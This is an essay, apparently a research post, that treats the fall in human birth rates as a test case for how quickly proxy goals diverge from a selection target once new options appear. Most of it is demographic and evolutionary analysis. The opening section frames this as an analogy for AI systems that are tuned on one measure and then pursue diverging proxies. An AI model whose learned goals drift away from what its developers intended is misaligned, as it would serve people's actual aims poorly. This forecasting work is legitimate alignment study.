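# How fast proxy goals come apart from their targets when new options appear: the fall in human fertility as a test case for AI

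## Background: natural selection, human drives and the fall in birth rates

In natural selection, inherited traits spread because organisms that have them leave more descendants than organisms that don't. Over a very long time, this process gave humans drives for food, sex, the respect of others and thriving children. Under past conditions, people who pursued these things also tended to leave many descendants, but that connection has weakened. Most people now are richer than their ancestors and have better birth control, and they have far fewer children than they could raise. In 1950, women worldwide had almost five children on average. Ritchie (2026), in *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level*, gives the present figure as 2.2.

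The fall in birth rates is a well-documented case of a more general problem, which is how long proxy goals keep serving a selection target after agents gain new options. Suppose that some process keeps the agents that do well on one measure and drops the rest. That measure is the selection target. The surviving agents pursue proxy goals, which are things that served the target in the conditions where the process shaped the agents. A new option is an action that the agents could not take, did not know of or could not afford before. The contraceptive pill and infertility treatment were both new options.

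People who forecast how AI systems will behave ask the same question about them. Developers adjust a system until it scores well on some measure, and it then meets situations the measure did not cover. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, sets out the usual argument that humans are the only intelligent agents so far to have gone through something similar, and their birth rates are dropping. dynomight adds that AI systems may face a much larger change in circumstances than humans did. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what happened to humans, which is more complicated than the argument suggests.

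### What natural selection rewards

For natural selection the target is inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes. Counting its children gets most of the way there. But relatives carry copies of the same genes, and an organism can spread those copies by helping its relatives to breed. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s how to count both routes, and *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* quotes the definition. Take the number of adult offspring that an individual has. Leave out whatever part of that number is due to the help or harm of others. Then add the effects of the individual's own actions on the offspring of everyone else, each weighted by relatedness (r), a measure of genetic similarity that is 1 for an identical twin, a half for a full sibling and 0 for a random member of the population:

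inclusive fitness = own adult offspring (without the effects of others) + r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + …

Here each b is the number of offspring that the individual's actions add to, or take from, one other organism. Leaving out the individual's offspring that are due to others' help prevents double counting, since a child who survives because of an aunt's help already counts towards the aunt's total.

Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour helping a relative when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the two, b is the number of extra offspring the relative raises because of the help, and c is the number of offspring the helper gives up. A woman who forgoes one child to help her full sister increases her own inclusive fitness if the sister raises more than two extra children because of that help. So a childless person can have some inclusive fitness, which a count of births does not measure.

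Biologists commonly hold that organisms act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, defend that view as a practical approximation, while accepting that other quantities, such as plain offspring number, accurately predict changes in gene frequencies in a wider range of mathematical models. The dispute continues, and *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* discusses a recent group of papers by Fromhage and colleagues, who argue that inclusive fitness fails to predict how organisms behave. The dispute matters little for explaining the fall in births, because a couple who could raise six children but have one, and do nothing comparable for their kin, do badly on any version of the measure.

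Evolution doesn't intend anything. As dynomight points out, when people write that evolution "tries" to maximise fitness, they are using shorthand for a mechanical process in which genes become more common if they lead their carriers to make more copies of them.

### Why people have drives and no wish for fitness

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued that selection could not have produced creatures that want descendants and work out how to get them, because no mind could work that way. An organism whose only rule was to maximise its offspring would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win", which specifies the result but doesn't show how to choose a move.

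An organism also cannot perceive its own fitness, because fitness depends on what happens to its descendants long after it has acted. It can perceive only cues. In Symons's example of male sexual attraction, selection could only have produced a mechanism that responds to visible features that reliably went with a woman's age in past environments, not one that detects age directly. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a related point in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. They argued that selection cannot "see" one organism in one situation and tailor its behaviour to fit. Selection acts through the average results of many past lives and leaves behind a collection of mechanisms that each did a particular job.

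The standard everyday example is the taste for sugar, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* discusses. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce and people needed the calories. Those who liked sweet food ate more of it and on average left more descendants, until everyone had the taste. Today a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in that environment, and people with the same taste buds eat so much that they become ill. If taste tracked fitness, a person with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to crave lettuce. This does not happen, because past selection produced the taste and its present effects on health do not change it. Only further selection could, and overeating is too recent a problem for much of that to have occurred. Symons calls the taste for sugar an adaptation whether or not it is adaptive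 now.

Sex works in much the same way. Without effective contraception, people who wanted sex had children, so selection could favor sexual desire without also producing a separate wish for a large family. Contraception lets people have sex without having children. Status presumably once brought allies, food and partners. In a modern economy, people often gain it through long education and a demanding career, which take up years in which they might have had children. The drive to care for children applies mainly to children who already exist, and parents who want each child to thrive may decide that they can do more for two than for five.

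These drives still seem to be strong. Using a psychologists' list of seven basic human goals, dynomight scored how strongly modern people still pursue each one, out of ten. Status got 10, finding a mate 8 and parenting 7, and the average was 8.2. The scores are invented, as dynomight says, so they are not evidence, but they help illustrate how people can still want roughly what their ancestors wanted while their fitness falls.

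dynomight's most striking example is sperm donation. One Dutch donor may have about 1,000 biological children, which is more than any ordinary way of life could produce, and yet hardly any men try to copy him. Donation did not exist in the past, so no drive points towards it. Against this, one can say that donation is an oddity and that births are falling mainly because people do not care enough about having children. For explaining birth statistics that objection seems right. It does not remove the other point, which is that an enormous opportunity for fitness goes unused and almost nobody minds. New options can help fitness too, of course: people freeze their eggs and go through difficult fertility treatment in order to have a child.

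The connection between human drives and reproduction can survive a change of environment. Farming changed diet, settlement, property and disease, but for thousands of years the old drives still led people to have many descendants. Symons reports Tooby's remark that people cannot have been behaving too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because the population has grown so much.

### Births, deaths and replacement

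Demographers measure the fall in birth rates in several ways, and the Population Reference Bureau's *Glossary of Demographic Terms* gives the standard definitions. The crude birth rate is the number of live births per 1,000 people in a year. It requires only counts of births and people, so historians can trace it a long way back. But it depends on age structure as well as behaviour, so a country full of young adults will have many births even if each woman has few children.

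The total fertility rate removes that defect. It is the sum of the birth rates of women at each childbearing age in a given year. This equals the number of children a woman would have if she lived through all those ages at that year's rates.

Neither measure allows for deaths, and the net reproduction rate does. It is the number of daughters a woman would have at current birth rates, allowing for the women who die before or during their childbearing years. A rate of 1 means replacement: each generation of mothers has exactly enough daughters to take its place. Roughly,

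net reproduction rate ≈ total fertility rate × share of births that are girls × share of girls who survive to have children.

When 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, girls make up about 0.488 of births. If 98% of them survive to childbearing age, the total fertility rate needed for replacement is 1 ÷ (0.488 × 0.98), or about 2.1, the familiar figure for rich countries. If only 93% survive, it is about 2.2, which is close to the right figure for the world as a whole, according to *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026).

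Fernández-Villaverde and Guner describe the broad pattern of the last two and a half centuries, known as the demographic transition. A country starts with high death rates and high birth rates. Deaths usually fall first, and the population grows fast until births fall too. A lasting fall in births is called the fertility transition. To date the stages, the two economists fit a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau to each country's crude birth and death rates. Their method does not assume that deaths fall first, so the usual order is a finding. In Great Britain, they date the start of the fall in deaths to 1793 and the start of the fall in births to 1884. For Turkey the years are 1917 and 1959, though 1917 is partly a projection because the early records are missing. Ethiopia's birth rate began to fall only in 1994 and is still falling.

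Researchers call the transition to low fertility nearly universal. Fertility remains high only in Africa, and it is falling there too, though the data there are thinner than for other regions. World population growth peaked at over 2% a year in the early 1960s and is now below 1%.

Birth rates have also kept falling after dropping below replacement. China's total fertility rate fell from 1.687 in 2010 to 0.999 in 2023, and South Korea's from 1.226 to 0.72. The global rate is 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, for the first time. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, notes that the UN's central projection has this happening about two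 decades from now. Aris also reports that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected, which is a reason to lean towards the earlier date.

### Wants, options and circumstances

Suppose that families in some country used to have six children and now have three. At least three different stories fit.

In one story, couples always wanted three children but had no good way to stop at three until they got contraception, which changed their options but not what they wanted. In another, parents wanted three children who would live to adulthood, and half of all children died. Once nearly all children survived, three births were enough. Here the circumstances changed, and the drop in births did not reduce fitness, because as many children grew up as before. The total fertility rate halved, while the net reproduction rate hardly moved. In the last story, couples used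 to want six children and came to want three, perhaps because the people around them had small families. Only this story involves value drift, which is a change in what people want rather than new behaviour arising from the same wants.

Real cases mix all of these categories, which also overlap. For example, a well-paid job for a woman is a new option, and it also raises the income she would give up by staying at home with a baby. Forecasters still need the distinction, because an agent with fixed wants and a growing list of options calls for a different forecast from an agent whose wants are changing.

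Evolutionary researchers divide along similar lines. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) sorts them into three camps. The first regards low fertility as a mismatch. On this view, people evolved to strive for sex and status without any explicit focus on family size, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction. The second assumes that people are good at weighing the costs and benefits of children in any environment, and tries to explain why small families became advantageous. The third studies culture, meaning the norms and values that people learn from one another.

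If small families are adaptive, as the second camp claims, their advantages should eventually lead to more descendants, but Colleran found no evidence that they do. The mismatch camp, which the AI argument relies on, is not in a strong position either. Colleran sets it aside after a few lines because it has produced almost no theoretical work on fertility decline.

Birth records show only what people did, so researchers must look elsewhere for what people wanted, and usually have to infer it. Symons observed that most people in industrial societies knowingly have fewer children than they could, since everyone has heard of couples of ordinary means with very large families. This rules out ignorance as the explanation for small families, but leaves open whether people lost a wish for many children or never had one.

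Economists with far more data reach a similar conclusion. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider smartphones and house prices as causes of the recent decline and find neither convincing. They settle on changed preferences and norms "more by elimination than by conviction". Their own conjecture, which is mostly about circumstances, is that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

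Surveys help somewhat because women report what they want. PRB uses such reports in part to define "unmet need", which applies to women who are sexually active and able to conceive, want to delay or limit births, and use no contraception. These women may well have more children than they want, while others may have fewer. Eastern Mirror (2025) describes a UN Population Fund report in which the real crisis is people's limited ability to decide freely whether, when and how many children to have. The same article gives India's total fertility rate as 2.0, an average that could easily include many women who have more children than they want and many who have fewer.

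## Choosing a measure of how far behaviour has departed from fitness

Anyone who uses the human case in a forecast has to measure how much people's choice to have few children affected their fitness, whatever their reasons for it. The result depends on the quantity counted and the baseline it is compared with. Reasonable choices of these put the start of the divergence anywhere from the 1790s to the 2020s.

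### What to count

Most accounts of the fertility decline use births per woman, which is well recorded. But this measure counts a child who dies at two, even though that child adds nothing to its parents' fitness. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* reports a suggestion that, for most of human evolution, women differed relatively little in how many children they bore and mainly in how many of those children survived. If that is right, a count of births leaves out most of what selection was acting on.

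Counting only the children who reach adulthood solves this problem. The net reproduction rate makes the same correction for a whole population, but it ignores when the children are born. Suppose women in two populations have 1.46 daughters each, at an average age of 25 in the first and 30 in the second. The first population grows by about 1.5% a year and the second by about 1.3%. Below replacement, earlier births speed up the decline. With 0.85 daughters per woman, the first population shrinks by 0.65% a year and the second by 0.54%, because each smaller generation replaces the last one sooner in the first population.

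To account for timing, we can weight each birth by e^(−ra), where a is the mother's age at the birth and r is the population's yearly growth rate. If the population grows by 2% a year, a birth to a mother aged 20 has a weight of 0.67, and a birth to a mother aged 35 has a weight of 0.50. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population*, women's age at first birth explained 15.9% of the variation in how much each of them contributed to population growth over 108 years.

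The net reproduction rate also doesn't count help given to relatives. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* reports that women whose maternal grandmother was alive when they were 15 had more children over their lives. The grandmother's help may account for some of those extra children, but the rate counts them all as the mother's. This is a problem when comparing individuals, but it hardly matters for a whole population, because the total includes every child regardless of who helped to raise it.

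Counting descendants several generations later comes closest to measuring fitness, but few datasets allow it. The best is from Sweden. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants born by the end of 2009. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have at Sweden's 2009 birth and death rates. They then multiplied each estimate by the descendant's relatedness to the original person (0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild and so on) and added up the results. For instance, a granddaughter expected to have 1.8 more children adds 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45 to her grandparent's score.

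This score takes about a century of records to compute, but simpler counts correlate with it. The correlation was 0.84 for a person's number of children, 0.97 for grandchildren and 0.73 for great-grandchildren. The last figure is lower because many great-grandchildren had not been born by 2009, so the count overstated the relative success of families that had their children young. In a modern population, then, a count of children is a decent stand-in for long-term fitness, and a complete count of grandchildren is a very good one.

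Total population is the easiest figure to find and the least useful. It can keep growing for decades after women stop replacing themselves, because past high birth rates leave many young women who have yet to have children. Longer lives also add to it, though a man who lives to ninety usually leaves no more descendants than if he had died at seventy. The size of the human population, which people sometimes cite as proof that evolution succeeded, is therefore weak evidence of what people now alive are doing.

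The difference between relative and absolute fitness complicates all of these measures. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) point out in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* that natural selection depends on relative fitness, meaning how a person does compared with the rest of the population. But average relative fitness is always 1, so it would not change if every family in the world went from six children to two. Relative fitness is therefore the right measure for finding which traits are spreading, but it cannot show how far a whole species has moved, which requires an absolute measure and a baseline.

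### Births can fall while fitness rises

The number of births can differ greatly from fitness. For example, if women average six births, 48.8% of the babies are girls, and 50% survive, the net reproduction rate is 6 × 0.488 × 0.50 = 1.46 daughters per woman.

| Births per woman | Share surviving | Surviving daughters per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1.46 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.07 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 0.72 |

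When births fall from six to five per woman, surviving daughters rise by 42%. Someone with only the birth records would conclude that people had started to turn away from reproduction, when the average woman was in fact leaving more surviving daughters than before. By the time births reach 1.5 per woman, both measures have fallen, births by 75% and surviving daughters by about half.

The first row's figure of 1.46 surviving daughters per woman is too high for the long-run past. A population growing at that rate would become several hundred thousand times larger in a thousand years, and no pre-industrial population did that. The long-run rate must have averaged only slightly more than 1. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* reports on a historical population in which mothers had 3.7 births on average and 65% of children reached age 15. That works out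 at 1.17 surviving daughters per mother, and fewer per woman, since some women had no children.

Three sets of family records give a rough long series. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to trace 437 Finnish mothers born between 1709 and 1815. These women had 2,888 children and 6,470 grandchildren. The mothers averaged 6.6 births, but their children, including those who died young, averaged only 2.24. Every child has two parents, so a population replaces itself when the average person born has two children. Halving 2.24 therefore gives a rough net reproduction rate of 1.12.

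We can treat the other records the same way. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) used a national genealogy with 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919. The Swedish data cover two more generations.

| People born | Children per person | Rough net reproduction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1741–1858 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
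| Iceland, 1810–1820 | 3.12 | 1.56 |
| Iceland, 1851–1860 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Sweden, 1915–1929 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Children of the Swedish group | 1.8 | 0.90 |

The table compares different countries and different kinds of record, so small differences mean little, but large ones are still informative. Finnish mothers had 6.6 births, while Swedes who had any children had 2.3, a fall of 65%, but the rough net reproduction rate fell by only 24%.

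A past baseline needs to average over a long period, as Iceland shows. Children per person there fell by more than a third in about forty years, to roughly replacement, without modern contraceptives and long before the country's fertility transition, which Lynch places after the Second World War. Anyone who took the 1810s as the normal level would find a large divergence by the 1850s and no new option to explain it. The early Icelandic records also need some care, because they give people born between 1710 and 1730 a mean lifespan of 63.7 years. That is hard to believe for the period, and probably means that the genealogy is missing many children who died young.

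Some evidence suggests that the early part of a fertility decline often only offsets falling deaths. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* describes a first phase in which fertility multiplied by life expectancy stays constant, so if life expectancy rises from 30 to 45, fertility falls by a third. In the second phase, parents put more into each child's education. Life expectancy includes deaths in old age, which do not affect fitness, so a constant product does not guarantee a constant net reproduction rate. But it suggests that a forecaster should not count the whole fall in births as divergence.

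### Past fitness or attainable fitness

There are two natural baselines. One is what people used to achieve:

divergence from past fitness = 1 − (current net reproduction rate ÷ past rate)

The other is what they could achieve now, given the food, medicine and money they have:

divergence from attainable fitness = 1 − (current net reproduction rate ÷ highest rate now possible)

The Hutterites, an Anabaptist group who live communally and shun birth control, are the usual yardstick for the highest possible fertility rate. *Reduced costs of reproduction in females mediate a shift* reports that they average around ten children, compared with slightly over one in parts of contemporary Europe.

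In the earlier example, if six births were all that women in the poor population could manage on the food they had, there was no gap between what they did and what they could do. Suppose food and medicine then improve, so that ten births with 85% survival become possible. That would give 4.15 daughters per woman, but women have five births and 2.07 daughters, which is 42% above past fitness and 50% below attainable fitness. With 1.5 births and 99% survival, they are about 50% below past fitness and 85% below attainable fitness.

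A gap opens on the attainable baseline as soon as conditions improve and births fail to rise, even if nobody changes their behaviour. People can marry at the same age as their parents and have the same number of children, while the number they could raise goes up.

I think the attainable baseline fits the theory better, because selection depends on people's reproductive success relative to others living under the same conditions, not relative to their ancestors.

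A woman who had ten children in modern Sweden would spread her genes faster than her neighbours, regardless of how many children Swedish women had in 1750. But measuring behaviour against the highest attainable fitness requires deciding what counts as attainable. If sperm donation counts, the Dutch donor with about 1,000 children becomes the yardstick for men, and a father of two has reached 0.2% of what was possible. One person may also be able to reach a level that everyone could not sustain together. If all women had ten children and 99% survived, the population would grow almost fivefold each generation, and the food and medicine needed to sustain this would soon run short. The Hutterite yardstick therefore works best for a single family in a society where most other families are small.

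The date of divergence depends heavily on the baseline. On Fernández-Villaverde and Guner's dates for Great Britain, a gap between actual and attainable fitness would have begun to open around 1793, as survival improved while birth rates stayed on their plateau. If divergence is measured by births alone, it began in 1884. Fitness must have fallen below its past level later still, because better survival made up for fewer births for some time.

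In the United States, births per woman fell from about 1880 to the mid-1930s, rose until the late 1950s and dropped below replacement by the mid-1970s, according to Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*. The lasting fall below replacement came nearly a century after the decline began. For humanity as a whole, fertility probably fell below replacement only around 2026.

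A forecaster can reasonably use both baselines, as long as they stay separate. Past fitness shows when behaviour began to do worse on the selection target, and attainable fitness shows how much of a new opportunity people leave unused. The past baseline is better for dating the start of the decline because it needs fewer guesses.

### Whether small families pay off later

All of this assumes that more children mean more fitness, which may not be true. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, notes that a "Darwinian demon" who reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Parents have limited food, money and time, and children who get less of these may die young or fail to marry. If a couple has n children and each child has q children, the couple has n × q grandchildren. When q falls fast enough as n rises, couples with fewer children have more grandchildren, so having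 fewer children increases their fitness even though it looks like a departure from it.

This could easily happen in pre-industrial Finland, where crops often failed and 5–10% of people ate emergency foods even in average years. Gillespie and colleagues divided their 437 mothers by whether their families owned land. Among the landless, births beyond about seven, which was close to the average family size, brought diminishing returns in grandchildren. Among landowners, the returns did not diminish. A smaller share of their children survived to breed as families grew, but those who did had more children of their own. So landowners had more reason than the landless to keep having children after about the seventh. Modern low fertility does not fit this pattern, since people far richer than those landowners stop at one or two.

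In Iceland, Lynch found that each additional sibling cost a person 0.07 children and about nine months of life. People with no siblings had 2.71 children on average, people with five had 2.38, and people with more than ten had 2.04. The cost is real but far too small to favour small families. Multiplying through, an only child gave its parents 2.71 grandchildren, while six children gave them about 14 and eleven gave them about 24. If each sibling costs 0.07 children, the number of grandchildren is

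n × (2.71 − 0.07 × (n − 1)),

which peaks at about 20 children, more than almost any woman could bear. For two children to be the best number, each sibling would have to cost 0.9 children, about thirteen times Lynch's estimate.

Observational studies like these can miss a trade-off, because richer parents can afford both more children and better care for each. They can also exaggerate one, because parents who lose a child often have another, so child deaths cause large families as well as the reverse. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) discuss both problems in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. Reviewing studies of populations with high fertility and high mortality, they found only one in which the number of surviving children fell at the highest levels of fertility. In all the others, more births went with more surviving children, even where each extra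 birth added less.

They did find that siblings compete where families pass on land or livestock. A land reform in rural Ethiopia served as a natural experiment. Where men inherited their land, those with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children, but siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed land. Parents in such societies, however, have usually dealt with this competition by favouring one heir, and have gone on having children in case the heir died.

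Modern economies might be different, because education is expensive and a child's prospects depend on it. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this explains both why parents have fewer children and why doing so does not maximise fitness. Among foragers, nearly all wealth was food, and the body turned extra food into more births. Money has no such link to reproduction. Parents' drive to build up wealth and skills once raised fitness but may now lower it.

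Their data include interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. An earlier analysis of men from the city found that modern fertility did not maximise fitness. Goodman and colleagues group it with several studies in which children from smaller families got more education or money but did not have more children themselves. Kaplan and colleagues call the sample representative, but Goodman and colleagues describe the earlier study as opportunistic sampling of men at service stations. The earlier study also followed only one generation of offspring.

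The Swedish study is a stronger test because it can detect a late payoff. Goodman and colleagues compared people whose parents had one or two children with people whose parents had seven or more, after adjusting for social class, the mother's age and other circumstances of birth. Those from small families had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 higher, and their advantage in entering university was 0.96 on a comparable scale. The benefits were largest in families that were already well off. They reached the great-grandchildren but weakened with each generation, and family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the children, 1.1% among the grandchildren and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren. In *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013) studied the same Swedes to see how the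 sex and relative age of siblings affect the disadvantage of growing up in a large family.

None of this led to more descendants. People from families of seven or more had 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.11). They also had 0.11 standard deviations more grandchildren and scored 0.12 higher on estimated long-term fitness, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. These differences are per person, and each large family had at least seven such people, compared with one or two in each small family.

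Goodman and colleagues also looked at how many children the 13,672 people had themselves. The number of later descendants rose almost linearly with the number of children, in richer and poorer families alike. It did not level off even in the largest families, whereas it would have fallen if an intermediate family size were best. The average was 1.7 children, far below any number that would have maximised fitness.

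The evidence comes from one region of one country with a generous welfare state, which may protect the children of large families from hardship they would face elsewhere. People from large families may also share their parents' tendency to have many children, for genetic or other reasons, and this could hide a modest reduction in their number of descendants caused by growing up with many siblings. But the hidden reduction would have to be very large for a family of two to match a family of six, because each of the two children would need three times as many descendants as each of the six.

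### The case that small families are adaptive after all

Defenders of the adaptive view have better arguments than pointing to well-educated grandchildren. *The marginal valuation of fertility* (2014), for example, argues that lifetime births are a poor measure of fitness because counting them treats early and late births alike and ignores the risks of reproduction. The paper applies a measure that includes timing and risk to family records from nineteenth-century Utah, and finds that each additional unit of reproductive effort adds much less fitness than the last. A well-timed smaller family can therefore match a larger one in fitness.

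This is a good reason to distrust studies that count lifetime births and find that no intermediate family size is best. The objection is weaker for modern populations, because people with small families now tend to have them late. In Sweden, people from high-status families had their first child at an average age of 27.2, compared with 25.8 for people from low-status families. Late births lower a small family's fitness further in a growing population, and although they raise it in a shrinking one, the gain is far too small to make up for having a third as many children.

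Evidence from Quebec is more direct. The economists Oded Galor and Marc Klemp studied family records from the Saint Lawrence Valley between 1608 and 1800, using the time from marriage to first conception as a sign of how fertile a couple was. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Marc Klemp*, the most fertile couples had more surviving children, but moderately fertile couples had more descendants in later generations. Only a study of several generations could have found this advantage of smaller families. The finding supports an advantage to having somewhat fewer children than the maximum in a pre-industrial farming colony. Applying it to families with only one or two children would be a large extrapolation.

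The hardest argument to test concerns rare disasters. Perhaps large families do better in ordinary times, but every few generations a famine or war kills mostly the poor, and small families that have kept their wealth together survive. Colleran describes several models of this kind, and four generations of peaceful Swedish history cannot rule them out. But the disaster would have to be extremely selective. Suppose couples in one lineage raise two children and couples in another raise four. After three generations the second lineage is eight times as large, so members of the first would have to be eight times as likely to survive for the two to end up the same size. Colleran reports that modellers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which late-breeding lineages with few children outcompete others.

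Some longer records now exist. *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (Young, Chesterton and colleagues, 2023) used Swiss genealogies to estimate the genetic contribution of 2,230 people about ten generations after their birth, and found that the number of children a person had still affected it. These people lived before modern low fertility, so the study does not test today's small families directly, but it is evidence against the idea that the advantage of having a large family routinely disappears over a few centuries.

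Work on other animals supports counting descendants at least as far as grandchildren. Spotted hyenas inherit social status, much as people inherit wealth, and *The legacy of privilege* finds that in both sexes the number of grandoffspring predicts long-term genetic contribution better than the number of offspring. Researchers have counted that far in Sweden, and people with large families still had more descendants. Unless evidence emerges of a later benefit from having fewer children, a forecaster should treat a couple who raise two children when they could have raised six as giving up about two-thirds of their attainable fitness.

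## Dating the start of the decline and measuring its speed

Few populations have the family trees needed to count grandchildren, so researchers who compare countries across two centuries use the crude birth rate instead. In *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space*, Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2024) collected 16,198 yearly birth rates from 186 countries, in a dataset going back to 1541. Birth rates fluctuate from year to year, so the economists needed a rule for finding the start and speed of each country's fall without judging them by eye.

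### Two plateaus and a straight line

The shape they fit is the one described earlier, with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. If the plateaus are at levels H and L, and the fall runs from year s to year e, the expected birth rate in year t is

- H, if t is no later than s
- H − (H − L) × (t − s) ÷ (e − s), if t lies between s and e
- L, if t is no earlier than e

and the actual rate differs from this by a random amount. The speed of the fall is (H − L) ÷ (e − s), in births per 1,000 people per year.

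To find the two dates and the levels H and L, they try every pair of dates. For each pair, ordinary least squares gives the H and L that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. They keep the pair with the smallest sum. Two hundred years of data allow 19,900 pairs, which a computer can test quickly.

Most countries' records are too short to show the whole shape, because many begin only after 1950 and many countries are still in the middle of their fall. So the economists fit six versions to each country: the full shape, and five with one or more pieces missing. They accept a more complicated version only if it fits significantly better. They also apply rules of thumb, such as rejecting an end date in the last 20 years of the data if the birth rate is still above 20, since a short pause can look like a plateau. By 2016, 80 of the 186 countries had finished their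 fall, 105 were partway through, and only Chad had not clearly begun.

The dates change fairly little when new data arrive, at least for countries where the decline is complete. In the 2024 paper the British decline runs from 1885 to 1937, and in the newer estimates of Fernández-Villaverde and Guner it runs from 1884 to 1939. The dates are less certain for unfinished declines, such as Liberia's, whose estimated start moved from 1982 to 1990.

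Other researchers use a threshold. *The end of the fertility transition in the developing world* (Bongaarts, 2002) counts a transition as under way once the total fertility rate is 5% below its peak, while *How Exceptional is the Pattern of Fertility Decline in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Bongaarts, 2013) uses 10%. Any threshold puts the start later than it really was. If a birth rate of 47 falls by 0.5 a year, it takes 4.7 years to drop by 5% and 9.4 years to drop by 10%. Researchers with the same data can therefore disagree by years about when people's behaviour changed.

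That disagreement is still small compared with the delay between the fall in deaths and the fall in births. By Fernández-Villaverde and Guner's dates, births began to fall 52 years after deaths did in Denmark and 91 years after in Great Britain. The gaps for Brazil and Ethiopia are 104 and 76 years, but these are rougher because early death records are missing and the economists had to extend the later trend backwards. Between 1793 and 1880, British birth rates showed no lasting fall that an observer could have extrapolated.

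### How fast births fell

The simplest measure of speed is the time from one plateau to the other. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner average this over all completed transitions, grouped by the period in which they began. Transitions that began before 1870 took more than 150 years on average. The average then falls to 90, 85, 50 and 35 years in successive periods, and to about 10 years for transitions that began after 1990.

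The last figure is misleading because it averages only completed transitions, which makes the typical fall look shorter than it is. The data end around 2022, so a fall that began in 1995 counts as complete only if it took 27 years or less. The average excludes Ethiopia, where fertility was still falling after 28 years. In the 2024 version of the dataset, none of the transitions that had begun after 1990 was complete, so the new average must come from a few very fast countries.

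The 35-year average has a milder form of the same problem. Fewer than one in five of the transitions that began between 1960 and 1990 had finished by 2016, based on the dates that Delventhal and colleagues list.

The slope of the fitted line avoids this problem because it can be calculated before a country's decline has finished. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner convert each slope into the number of years a fall of 20 births per 1,000 people would take. Denmark's birth rate fell by 0.20 births per 1,000 people a year, so a fall of 20 would take 20 ÷ 0.20 = 100 years.

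| Country | Fitted fall | Slope (births per 1,000 per year) | Years for a 20-point fall | Generations of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1886–1983 | 0.20 | 100 | 3.3 |
| Great Britain | 1884–1939 | 0.36 | 56 | 1.9 |
| Brazil | 1956–2010 | 0.58 | 34 | 1.1 |
| Ethiopia | 1994, unfinished | 0.69 | 29 | 1.0 |

The length of a decline and its slope can give quite different impressions of its speed. Great Britain and Brazil took almost the same time to go from plateau to plateau, 55 and 54 years, but the British rate fell by about 20 points and the Brazilian rate by about 31.

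The last column depends on the length of a generation, which is roughly the average age of mothers when their children are born. In Germany this was 31.9 in 2025, up 4.0 years since 1991 (马, 2026, *2025年德国总和生育率降至近30年来最低水平*). The column uses 30 years as a reasonable round figure, and using 25 would raise all the generation counts by a fifth. With either figure, the fastest falls took little more than one generation. The women having small families at the end were often the daughters of the women who had large ones at the start, and must have inherited much the same drives.

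### Whether later falls are still getting faster

A forecaster would like to know whether the speed keeps rising. Delventhal and colleagues give the average slope and the average starting birth rate for each period. The last two columns here are 20 divided by the slope and half the starting rate divided by the slope. The completed lengths come from Fernández-Villaverde and Guner.

| Start of the fall | Average length if completed (years) | Average slope | Years for a 20-point fall | Years to halve the birth rate |
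|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1870 | over 150 | 0.19 | 105 | 112 |
| 1870–1900 | 90 | 0.32 | 63 | 56 |
| 1900–1930 | 85 | 0.32 | 63 | 59 |
| 1930–1960 | 50 | 0.55 | 36 | 37 |
| 1960–1990 | 35 | 0.54 | 37 | 41 |
| After 1990 | about 10 | 0.50 | 40 | 46 |

Completed transitions get shorter with each row, but the declines stop getting steeper, starting with those that began after 1930. At 0.50 points a year, a birth rate in the high forties would fall by only 5 points in ten years, so the "about 10" figure cannot describe a typical recent transition.

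The most recent falls take somewhat longer to halve births than those that began between 1930 and 1960, because later starters began from higher rates. Much of Europe already had fairly low birth rates for a high-mortality society before its transition, since people married late and many never married. A fall of 20 points was more than half of a typical starting rate around 1900, but about 43% of one after 1990. The proportional fall is more useful for measuring divergence from a baseline.

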